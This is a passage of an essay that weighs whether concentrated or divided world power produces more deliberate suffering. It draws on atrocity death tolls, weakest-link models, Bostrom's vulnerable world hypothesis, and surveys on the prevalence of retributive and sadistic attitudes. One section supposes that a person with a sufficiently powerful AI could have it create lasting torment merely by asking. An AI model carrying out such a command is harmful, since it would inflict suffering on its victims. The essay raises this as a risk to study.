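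Other hatreds have more targets in a larger population. The same essay reports an online survey in six countries, with 1,084 participants after screening, that asked what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. More than half answered 1% or higher, and a quarter answered 7% or higher. Answers to such an abstract question are weak evidence of what anyone would do with power. Taken at face value, though, they imply that the number of victims would rise in proportion to the number of people ruled, which is close to a linear harm function.

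The group of people considered guilty can also grow. In a *purity spiral*, members of a movement compete to prove their commitment by demanding harsher measures, as happened in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and in Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposes a milder penalty risks becoming a suspect, so the movement can keep finding new enemies among the people it controls.

### What the death tolls can test

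Historical records include death tolls but no measurements of deliberate suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compiles 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest account for 181 million (68%) of those deaths, an average of about 18 million each, while the other 106 averaged 0.8 million.

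In the essay's breakdown by type of regime, totalitarian regimes caused 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes 30%, and democracies less than 3%. The 60% corresponds to 153 million deaths, which implies a total of about 255 million instead of 266 million, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. Fanatical actors under any kind of government caused 69% of the deaths.

If states differ enough in size, a few enormous atrocities would dominate the total death toll even if harm grew only in proportion to power. Their dominance therefore doesn't show that harm grows faster than power. The Taiping Rebellion and Mao's rule are both among the ten worst atrocities, and both took place in China, where a given rate of killing causes far more deaths than it would in a smaller country. To find out how harm grows with power, one has to divide deaths by the number of people under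 the killers' control.

These cases alone aren't a safe basis for a curve of harm against size, because the dataset includes a regime only if it killed more than 100,000 people. That is a tenth of the population for a regime ruling one million people, but one in 5,000 for a regime ruling 500 million. A state of one million that killed 5% of its people doesn't appear, nor do cruel rulers who killed few. The total is therefore tilted towards large states, and the small states that do appear must have killed a large share of their people.

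Other choices affect the ranking. The essay splits the Second World War into three entries but says that a single entry would also be defensible. It calls the estimates uncertain, especially for the Dungan Revolt in nineteenth-century China. It excludes accidental famines and the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800. These choices and uncertainties don't undermine the finding that totalitarian regimes killed a very large number of people, but they make small differences between categories hard to interpret.

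The 60% figure also needs to be compared with the share of people totalitarian regimes governed, which was far below 60% of everyone who has lived since 1800. Communist states governed a little over a third of humanity at their peak, which lasted for only part of that period, and many of them were not totalitarian throughout. Deaths per person ruled were therefore almost certainly higher under totalitarian governments than elsewhere. This is evidence about a type of government that both large and small states have had.

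### Cambodia and China

Two communist dictatorships of very different size allow a rough check. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from April 1975 until a Vietnamese invasion removed them in January 1979. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996) that about 1.7 million people, 21% of a population of about 7.9 million, died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease.

Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation, caused about four years of famine in China from 1958. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), estimates at least 45 million premature deaths in a population of roughly 650 million, or about 7%. Yang Jisheng's *Tombstone* (2008) gives 36 million, or between 5% and 6%.

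China's regime killed many more people than Cambodia's but a much smaller fraction of those it ruled. Had China lost the same fraction as Cambodia, about 137 million people would have died. If harm grew with the square of the population, the predicted deaths in China would exceed its population. On Dikötter's figures, China had about 82 times Cambodia's population and 27 times its deaths. A power law fitted to those two points has harm growing with population to the power of roughly 0.75, which implies that dividing one ruler's population equally among ten rulers would multiply expected deaths by about 1.8. Two cases cannot establish such a relationship; they only suggest that harm grows more slowly than population.

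Counting only direct killing widens the gap. Dikötter attributes about 2.5 million of the deaths in China to torture or summary killing, or 0.4% of the population. Researchers commonly attribute about half of the Cambodian deaths to execution, which would be around 10% of the population.

Cambodia, however, is famous because it was so extreme. Most small dictatorships killed far less than a fifth of their people. Small states greatly outnumber giant ones, so they have more chances to produce an extreme case, and the highest death rate will probably occur in a small state even if size has no effect. A fair test would compare all cruel rulers of small states with all cruel rulers of large ones, including those who killed few people. No dataset makes this comparison, partly because historians usually identify cruel rulers by their death tolls.

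The comparison does count against the strong claim that a ruler needs to control a large share of the world to reach an extreme level of violence against the people they rule. Cambodia had about 0.2% of the world's population at the time.

### Deaths are not torment

Even perfect death tolls would not measure suffering, because killing people ends their suffering, and a ruler who wants victims to suffer has a reason to keep them alive. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented treason, and then shot them. A death toll counts each of them the same as someone who died instantly in an air raid. North Korea has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, although most of its people live in misery.

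Many intentional deaths also lack a cruel motive. The First World War is among the ten worst atrocities in the dataset, but the essay attributes it mainly to geopolitical competition, and soldiers on both sides killed to win. The essay uses deaths as its measure because they are far easier to measure than changes in quality of life and tend to accompany oppression and torture. Deaths are a reasonable basis for ranking atrocities, but using them to estimate how deliberate suffering grows with power could be badly misleading if large regimes killed their enemies quickly while small ones kept them in camps, or the reverse.

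The choice of how to measure power causes a similar problem. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which the essay classes as the three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, have about 2% of the world's people but produce 0.5% of its economic output. Their harm per unit of power therefore looks four times as great if power is measured by output rather than population. Population has been the natural measure because tyrants have so far needed existing people as victims. If resources could one day be turned directly into minds capable of suffering, wealth would be a better measure, and we could learn even less about the curve from the historical record.

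### Power within a state and power in the world

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known argument that concentrated power leads to mass killing. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments had murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He called such killing *democide*. He concluded that governments kill more when they have more power over their people and face fewer checks, and he proposed democracy as the remedy.

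Rummel's critics have mostly attacked his numbers. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić compared Rummel's estimates for Yugoslavia with more careful demographic work and found them far too high. Rummel gathered published estimates of varying quality and derived a middle figure from them. This method tends to exaggerate death tolls, because no estimate can fall below zero but propagandists can guess as high as they like. Rummel also made large revisions, such as adding about 38 million deaths from China's great famine, which he had originally left out. This roughly doubled his total for communist China.

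Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examines which episodes of state failure since 1955 led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocracy raised the risk, as Rummel would expect, but so did political upheaval, earlier genocides, an exclusionary ideology and rule by an ethnic minority. These findings complicate the explanation more than the numbers. Unchecked power appears to be one cause among several, and countries in turmoil often develop more than one at once.

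Even if Rummel was right about the direction of the effect, his claim concerns how a government is organised internally, whereas the harm function concerns how much of the world that government holds. Pol Pot, for example, had almost unlimited power over a very small share, while a large democracy has a large share and many internal checks. Rummel's own figures show how much concentration of power and share of the world can differ: he put democide at roughly 8% of the population per year under the Khmer Rouge and roughly 0.1% in communist China. The Chinese average covers almost four decades, including the calmer years after Mao. Adding the famine would double it, but the Khmer Rouge rate would still be more than thirty times as high.

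Leopold II's rule of Belgium and the Congo is another example. He reigned in Belgium under a constitution with an elected parliament, but ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. His rule of the Congo is among the ten worst atrocities in the dataset, with greed as its main cause. His character and total resources were the same in both countries, but other people could restrain him only in Belgium.

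Elections, courts and a free press affect whether a state will act cruelly, so they change p, the chance that the actor is cruel, and not h(r). They also work at any size, so even a world government could have them. Dividing one dictatorship into ten would give each dictator a smaller share of the world but the same unchecked power over the people under his rule.

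## What if one cruel actor with a small share can harm everyone?

So far, we have assumed that a cruel ruler's victims all live inside that ruler's own share of the world. But the size of a cruel actor's share would hardly matter for weakest-link harm, such as a disease that spreads everywhere from one laboratory.

### The lowest dike

Economists have studied this problem in public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. They traditionally assumed that individual contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Everyone gets only as much of a *weakest-link* good as the smallest contribution provides, and as much of a *best-shot* good as the largest contribution provides.

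His main example of a weakest link is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. If nine dikes are three metres high and the tenth is one metre high, a two-metre rise in the sea floods the whole island. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because if ten laboratories look for one, one success may be enough for everybody.

Restraint from cruelty can work in the first two ways. If harm stays within each actor's share, each actor who shows restraint protects the people in that share and so adds to the total number protected. If one actor can harm people in every share, which is the weakest-link case, everyone is only as safe as the least restrained actor allows.

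The island example also shows that the weakest-link model fails when people can protect themselves separately. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander can build a dike around all of their land, including the side that faces the neighbour. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. Each half has a coast twice as long as one side of the square, and a dike all the way round it would be three sides long. Each owner can therefore stay dry, whatever the neighbour does, by building a dike 50% longer than their coast. Similarly, a disease would not be a weakest-link harm if countries could keep it out by closing their borders.

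### A hundred actors with a 1% chance each

Suppose total suffering is H if any actor is cruel and zero otherwise. Expected suffering is then H times the chance that at least one actor is cruel, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The percentages below are again illustrative.

If p is 1%, a singleton gives an expected suffering of 0.01H. A hundred independent actors with the same p give

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) × H = 0.63H,

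which is 63 times as much.

Shares no longer appear in the formula, so an actor with a thousandth of the world adds as much risk as an actor with half of it. Correlation between the actors' characters, which didn't affect the average when harm was proportional, now strongly affects expected suffering. If the hundred actors are always alike, either all of them are cruel or none is, and expected suffering stays at 0.01H. If no two are ever cruel together, the hundred 1% chances add up to a certainty that one of them is cruel, and expected suffering is H.

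Making people less cruel also achieves less when there are many actors. Halving p halves expected suffering under a singleton. With a hundred independent actors, it lowers expected suffering from 0.63H to 0.39H. With a thousand, it barely lowers expected suffering, because at least one actor is still almost certain to be cruel.

### A minimum share

A harm that reaches everyone may still be expensive to cause. Suppose it takes 2% of the world's resources. With up to fifty equal actors, each has enough, and the risk climbs to nearly 40%. With fifty-one, each has about 1.96%, and the risk drops to zero if they cannot pool their resources. If cruel actors can find one another and cooperate, the risk falls but does not disappear:

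| Equal actors | 1 | 10 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering without pooling | 0.01H | 0.10H | 0.39H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected suffering if cruel actors pool | 0.01H | 0.10H | 0.39H | 0.09H | 0.26H | 0.08H |

With 51 to 100 actors, any two cruel ones together have enough, so the risk rises again as the number of possible pairs grows. With 101 actors, it takes three cruel ones. A cruel actor might also buy or steal what it lacks from actors who don't know how it will be used.

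When shares are unequal, a world with many actors can be safer than the number of actors suggests. If one actor holds half of all resources and a hundred others hold 0.5% each, only the largest actor can cause the harm, and expected suffering is 0.01H.

Keeping each actor's share below the minimum needed to harm everyone is a fragile defence because technology tends to get cheaper. With fifty-one equal actors who don't pool resources, each holds about 1.96%. If the minimum fell from 2% to 1.9%, expected suffering would rise from zero to 0.40H, even though nobody became crueller and no resources changed hands.

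### Mistakes and malice

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same at-least-one formula to well-meaning agents. Each agent can carry out a project alone and must judge whether it would do more good than harm. If the project is harmful, p is each agent's chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, and the formula gives the chance that at least one goes ahead. When the standard deviation of their errors equals the size of the harm, a single agent goes wrong about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 50%.

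One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Austin did not want to ruin anyone's land, and the unilateralist's curse would exist even if no one were cruel. Because error causes it, well-meaning agents can reduce it by sharing what they know, taking a majority vote or demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. These remedies do little against a cruel actor, who causes harm on purpose rather than by mistake and has no reason to respect the vote.

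Bostrom and colleagues also discuss cases in which one actor can block a project that everyone else supports, as when a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. A veto is another way for a small actor to have an effect far out of proportion to its share. A cruel government that could veto a joint rescue could prolong suffering in other countries while losing almost nothing itself.

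Acting alone can also do good. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the paper's own caveat that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam, probably acted against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. Exposing cruelty can be a best-shot good, because one official who leaks evidence of a secret prison may be enough to expose it.

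### Easy bombs and easy plagues

In his later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers malice rather than error. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing or global governance. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation, even if doing so would badly harm them, the "apocalyptic residual".

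His examples include two kinds of harm that have different implications for dividing power. An easily made bomb would let one person destroy one city, so devastating civilisation would take hundreds of bombers. Their harm would add up even if they did not cooperate. He also imagines a disease that five semi-skilled people could create in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. This is weakest-link harm in the strict sense, because one such group would be enough.

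Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. It might be one or many thousands, and halving the residual prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if our uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving makes the difference in 5% to 10% of cases.

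In reply, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed shrinking the residual anyway through deradicalisation, and mapping where dangerous technologies lie. Such a programme would help more against the bombers, whose harm adds up, than against the makers of the disease, because even a very successful programme might leave one group of five.

### How long would a civilisation last?

John Sotos, a physician, turned the same reasoning into a survival curve. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, lets E be the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

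C(y) = (1 − P)ᴱʸ.

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the world to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each leader's yearly chance, P, could be at most 0.035%, or about one in 2,900.

Biotechnology might enormously increase E, the number of actors able to destroy civilization. As a rough guide to how many people have relevant skills, scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 listed more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more publications. If E rose to 10,000 and P, each actor's yearly chance of causing the destruction, were one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the chance of destruction within the first ten years would be 1%. If E were a million, P would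 have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk under 1%.

A low average doesn't protect civilisation from one determined person. If anyone with the means has P = 1, civilisation ends within the year, however harmless everyone else is.

The formula holds under its assumptions, but its inputs are weak. Being able to write an article about genetics is very different from being able to make and spread a weapon. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson argued in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) that a biological attacker must succeed at a chain of difficult steps, so a few powerful organisations may pose more risk than many weak individuals. P is also a guess, and because it covers accidents and incompetence as well as hatred, it can't be used to estimate cruelty.

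Sotos also claims that any variation in P around its average makes survival less likely. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but not if everyone is equally dangerous and we are unsure how dangerous that is. Suppose E is 10,000 and P is equally likely to be zero for everyone or two in ten million for everyone. The chance of surviving 700 years is then about 62%, compared with 50% if P is known to be one in ten million.

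### Killing people and keeping them in pain

Someone can want to end the world without wanting anyone to suffer. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorts dangerous agents by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war or cause human extinction, and doesn't list lasting suffering as a goal. In earlier work, Torres asked who would press a button that instantly killed everyone. A person who thinks life contains too much pain might press it out of a kind of mercy, while a sadist who enjoys having captives would have a reason not to, since they would all die. We therefore can't infer much about the number of cruel actors from the number of people who want to destroy the world.

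Destruction and torture also differ in cost. Destruction can take a single cheap act. A contagious disease, for example, can keep spreading after the attacker runs out of money or dies. A torturer has to keep the victims alive, confined and within reach for as long as the suffering is to last. If holding one captive costs c a year and the world's annual income is Y, an actor with a share r of that income can hold at most rY/c captives, so doubling the share doubles the maximum. Captives may work for their own upkeep, as they do in labour camps, but guards and fences still cost money.

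A destructive act can cause terrible suffering before it kills. If a disease tormented eight billion people for two weeks, it would cause about 300 million person-years of suffering. That is less than 0.1% of the 400 billion person-years a ruler would cause by keeping the same number of people in equal pain for fifty years.

Even a small amount of weakest-link harm can matter, though, when there are many actors. Let w be the fraction of a cruel sole ruler's harm that any cruel actor could inflict on the world by itself, and let the rest be proportional to the actor's share. With a hundred independent actors and p = 1%, expected suffering is

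(1 − w) × 0.01H + w × 0.63H.

| Fraction w that any cruel actor can inflict alone | Expected suffering, relative to a singleton |
|---|---|
| 0.08% (the two-week disease) | 1.05 times |
| 1% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 7 times |

The disease adds only about 5%, but division would be far more dangerous if a small actor could inflict a tenth of a world tyrant's harm. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that more owners of powerful AI make a vicious one more likely. That argument concerns destruction, and it extends to lasting suffering only if w is not tiny.

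### Harm that outgrows its author

One way a small actor might cause lasting suffering beyond its means is by seizing victims from elsewhere. Islamic State captured several thousand Yazidi women and children in 2014 while it controlled a tiny share of the world's resources. Such raids give a small tyrant more victims than live under its rule, but it still has to hold them. Many of the Yazidi captives escaped or were freed as the group lost territory.

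A self-sustaining process would be worse, because it could continue without the actor who started it. Landmines partly fit this description, since they keep maiming people decades after the armies that laid them have left. But landmines do not multiply, so the harm still depends on how many an army could afford. For the harm not to depend on the actor's resources at all, a process would have to spread unaided, use other people's resources and leave its victims alive. It is speculative whether anyone could build such a process. It would also give the rest of the world more time to respond than sudden destruction does. Sotos writes that one difficulty in defending against an engineered disease is that people must develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold, whereas a remedy for lasting suffering would still be useful years later.

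An actor with a weapon that could kill billions might also threaten to use it unless others handed over victims or left its prisons alone. The threat would work only while others believed it, and an actor that wanted to keep enjoying its power would have a strong reason not to carry it out.

### What a singleton would have to do

A singleton removes weakest-link harm only if it is free of cruelty itself and can stop every subject who could cause such harm. Having no rivals is not enough, because a laboratory worker with a dangerous virus could harm everyone without competing for world power.

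Suppose a singleton has a million subjects who could each cause H, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is 63%. If the singleton has a 1% chance of being cruel and cannot stop anyone, expected suffering is 0.64H, about the same as with a hundred unpoliced actors. Stopping 90% of attempts reduces it to 0.10H, and stopping 99% reduces it to 0.02H. At 99%, half of the remaining expected suffering comes from the chance that the singleton itself is cruel, which policing its subjects cannot reduce.

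Bostrom describes one possible form of near-perfect policing, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He admits that it could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". A cruel singleton could use the same tags to find people in hiding, so a system that protects the world from cruel individuals would also let a cruel ruler do more harm. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests designing the system to work only with the permission of several independent parties.

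Others doubt that the danger justifies such measures. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Separate states could also police their own people, but a single state that refused would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom concludes that some vulnerabilities require global enforcement as well. That enforcement could be narrow. For example, an international body could have the power to inspect every laboratory while states kept control of their armies, taxes and courts. The states would still be separate actors in most respects, and a cruel official at the inspectorate would not control the world's resources.

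If one cruel actor can harm everyone and a singleton can police everyone, the singleton is safer unless it is much more likely to be cruel than each actor it replaces. Suppose each actor independently has a 1% chance of being cruel. A singleton that replaces a hundred of them is the worse option only if its own chance of being cruel is above 63%. That threshold falls to 9.6% if it replaces ten actors and to 2% if it replaces two.

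## Does the number of actors change how much power cruel people hold?

A singleton's chance of being cruel depends on who ends up in charge. To isolate that factor, we can again assume that harm is proportional to resources and stays within each actor's share. Expected harm then depends only on each actor's chance of being cruel, weighted by its share of resources.

### More cruel actors, less cruel power

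A higher chance that at least one of many actors is cruel doesn't necessarily mean that cruel people hold more power. Suppose one world has twenty cruel actors with 0.1% of all resources each, and another has a single cruel actor with 30%. Cruel actors control only 2% of the first world's resources, so if deliberate suffering is proportional to the resources they control, the second world contains fifteen times as much of it.

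Ideological fanatics also seem to have less power today than their numbers alone would give them. If so, an equal division of the world would give them more. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6% to 12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. This estimate is very rough and mainly uses support for ideological violence in surveys as a proxy. The three authoritarian states that the essay considers clearly fanatical produce only 0.5% of the world's output. The comparison is loose because fanatics elsewhere also control resources, and many fanatics would not torment anyone.

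*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a 2018 remark in which the philosopher William MacAskill imagined giving each of ten billion people a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade afterwards. Before any trade, the share-weighted chance of cruelty would equal the proportion of people who are cruel. Any other arrangement does better than this if cruel people get less than their proportional share, and worse if they get more.

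### A contest for sole power

Suppose a hundred contenders compete to rule the world and one of them is cruel. If they all have the same chance, the cruel one wins with probability 1%. Now suppose the cruel contender is five times as likely to win as each of the others, because it will betray or kill allies where they would hesitate. Its chance of winning is then 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%.

Careful screening could instead lower the cruel contender's chance of winning. If it leaves them with only a fifth of a ticket, that chance falls to 0.2/99.2, or about 0.2%.

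More generally, let c be the fraction of contenders who are cruel. Let k, the *selection factor*, be the number of times more likely a cruel contender is to win than a decent one. The winner is then cruel with probability

kc / (kc + 1 − c).

The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Cruel contenders | Winner cruel after a ruthless contest (k = 5) | Winner cruel after screening (k = 1/5) |
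|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 55.6% | 4.8% |

If the hundred contenders divided the world equally instead of fighting over it, expected suffering would be 0.01H. It would be 0.048H under a sole ruler who won the ruthless contest and 0.002H under one who passed the screening. Concentrating power can therefore cause almost five times as much expected suffering as dividing it, or a fifth as much, depending on how the ruler is selected.

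The table also shows that how contenders are selected can matter as much as how many of them are cruel. A ruthless contest in which 1% of contenders are cruel carries about the same risk as a screened contest in which 20% are.

A selection factor of 5 can come from several smaller advantages, because people usually reach the top in stages and the factors for the stages multiply. If a politician has to win five successive struggles, and a cruel politician is 40% more likely than a decent rival to win each one, the overall factor is 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

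### Ten small tyrannies

Dividing the world doesn't lower the share of power that cruel people are expected to hold if the same kind of contest decides who rules each part. Suppose ten regions each hold a ruthless contest, and 1% of the contenders in each are cruel. Every region then has a 4.8% chance of a cruel ruler, so the expected share of the world under cruel rulers is also 4.8%. Breaking up a dictatorship among the generals who fought to control it could have this result.

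Division helps when winning a small share takes less ruthlessness than winning everything. If the ten regional winners went on to fight for the whole world, and cruelty doubled a contender's chances relative to a decent rival, the final winner would be cruel about 8% of the time. If they instead chose a world leader by a process that halved a cruel contender's relative chances, the figure would be about 2.6%. The comparison therefore depends on the extra selection in going from ten rulers to one, since the regional contests affect both outcomes, however brutal they were.

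Wider access to power also brings in new people, who may be better or worse than those already there. Suppose nine of ten equal actors each have a 1% chance of being cruel and the tenth has a 10% chance, so the average is 1.9%. A newcomer with a 3% chance raises the average to 2.1% by replacing one of the nine, but lowers it to 1.2% by replacing the tenth. A newcomer who is more likely than average to be cruel can therefore still lower the average, depending on whose share they take.

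Newcomers to a contest for sole power can change the chance that the winner is cruel. If 1% of a hundred contenders are cruel and a hundred newcomers join, 3% of whom are cruel, then 2% of all contenders are cruel. With a selection factor of 5, meaning a cruel contender is five times as likely to win as one who isn't cruel, the chance of a cruel winner is about 9%, compared with 4.8% without the newcomers.

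Easier access might also make cruelty less of an advantage in contests for power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that AI could allow coups that rely on sophisticated manipulation and involve little bloodshed, which would widen the pool of potential plotters. The additional plotters would include ambitious people unwilling to order a massacre. There could then be more coups but a smaller proportion of cruel winners.

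### How many people want a hell?

No study measures c, the fraction of people who would create deliberate suffering if they had the power. The most direct evidence comes from the survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, whose respondents answered questions about how many people deserve unbearable pain forever and whether anyone should inflict it. The survey included 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, of whom 1,084 remained after screening.

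The researchers dropped people who failed either of two attention checks, did not claim to have answered with complete honesty, or gave no valid age between 18 and 110. They also dropped people whose answers clearly contradicted each other, such as by saying that 80% of all people deserve extremely happy lives and that 40% deserve unbearable pain forever. These add up to 120%, above the researchers' limit of 110%.

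They called a participant "consistent and concerning" if three things were true:

1. The participant agreed, with a score of at least 5 out of 7, that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
2. When asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, the participant chose "Forever".
3. The participant said that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

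Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three criteria, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The shares were slightly lower when the researchers replaced the first criterion with either of two other statements: that the world should have a system that inflicts such pain on deserving people, or that the participant would create one if able. The second statement comes closest to what "cruel actor" means here, and with it the shares were 7% to 11% in the first three countries and 16% to 23% in the others.

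The combined measure is much stricter than any single question. In Pakistan, 51% of the respondents kept in the sample agreed with creating hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met the third criterion as well. Someone clicking at random would meet all three about 4% of the time, so random clicking alone would not explain the results.

The researchers nevertheless advise caution. Paid participants may hurry, and some may have treated the question mainly as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent. Words can change meaning in translation, and people who take online surveys are not typical of their countries. In the United States, 39% of those recruited through one online platform were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% through another. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample remained after the exclusions, the lowest rate of the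 six countries. Under stricter exclusions, which left 748 people overall, the answers were similar but somewhat less retributive.

Most people who say in a survey that they favour hell would presumably be unwilling to create one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this gap between saying and doing may shrink, because a person with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to tell it what they want. The survey suggests that the retributive motive is not extremely rare, but the evidence is too weak to supply a value of c for the model.

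### Psychopathy and everyday sadism

Researchers have studied psychopathy for longer, but they disagree about where to set the cutoff. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 16 samples and 11,497 people, and estimated a prevalence of 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Prevalence in the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

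Much of the variation depends on how the studies measured psychopathy. The combined estimate was 1.2% for studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (a standard rating scale based on interviews and case files) or one of its versions, and 5.4% for those that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires. Seven of the 16 samples consisted of university students, and their combined rate was 8.1%, compared with 1.9% in samples from the wider community. A later study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), applied six definitions to the same 682 people and found consistently low rates.

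None of these percentages measures how common cruelty is. A psychopath may feel no guilt about hurting people who are in the way, yet have no wish to hurt anyone else. With great power, they might cause enormous suffering as a side effect. Someone who believes that sinners deserve endless torment may be warm and conscientious in daily life and score low on every measure of psychopathy.

Sadism is closer to the trait in question. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus tested whether ordinary people who score high on sadism questionnaires also behave sadistically. They offered 71 participants a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs in a grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets or enduring ice-cold water. The grinder was a sham and no bugs died. Slightly more than a quarter chose the killing job, and they tended to have higher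 sadism scores than the rest.

In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Those with high sadism scores gave louder blasts once they knew the opponent would not retaliate. They also worked through a boring task to earn the chance to attack, but people high in the other dark traits did not. This is good evidence that some people will make a small effort to hurt someone who poses no threat.

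It is much weaker evidence about how many people would do so on a large scale. The first experiment forced everyone to choose something unpleasant, so someone who hated cleaning toilets might have killed bugs without enjoying it. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review of the field, notes that sadism research relies almost exclusively on self-reports and that high scorers don't always behave like sadists. In some later bug-grinding studies, enjoyment was associated mainly with coldheartedness, a component of psychopathy. People probably also understate how much they enjoy others' pain because they want to look good.

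### Do cruel people live in some countries more than others?

If dark traits vary between countries, the share-weighted chance of cruelty might depend on which countries hold power. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries to measure the Dark Factor, a general tendency to put one's own interests first even when this harms others, and to justify doing so. Average scores were higher in countries that had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about two decades earlier.

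The University of Copenhagen (2025), where three of the researchers work, describes the relationship as moderate. It lists Indonesia and Mexico among the countries with higher scores, and Denmark and New Zealand among those with lower scores. Zettler argues that even small differences can have large social effects.

A small difference in averages can matter a great deal at the extreme. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and the dangerous people are those more than three standard deviations above one country's average. If another country's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, the share of its people above the same threshold is nearly twice as large.

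But the study is weak evidence about where cruel people live. It shows a correlation, so it can't establish that bad conditions make people worse. The data came from online questionnaires, and people in some cultures avoid extreme answers. Every country's average was below the middle of the scale, so a habit of choosing answers near the middle would make a country's score too high. The Dark Factor also covers ordinary selfishness, and a country's average citizen may have little in common with whoever gains control of the country.

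### Who rises?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power, citing Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, among others. Several showed personal sadism as well as political ruthlessness. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing victims, and Hitler reportedly watched a film of the 1944 plotters being hanged repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann suggest that narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power and may help people get it.

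Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that hindsight may distort the picture, because historians look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and may overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Some autocrats were also comparatively benign. Althaus and Baumann name Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who all rose within fairly autocratic systems.

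The selection factor k compares winners with the people they defeated, so we could not calculate it from even a perfect record of dictators' characters. Suppose half of all successful dictators were cruel. Then k would be 4 if a fifth of the contenders had been cruel, but 1 if half had been, which would mean the contests had not favoured cruelty. Biographers write mostly about the winners, and some of the losers, such as Stalin's rivals in the Bolshevik leadership, were also ruthless.

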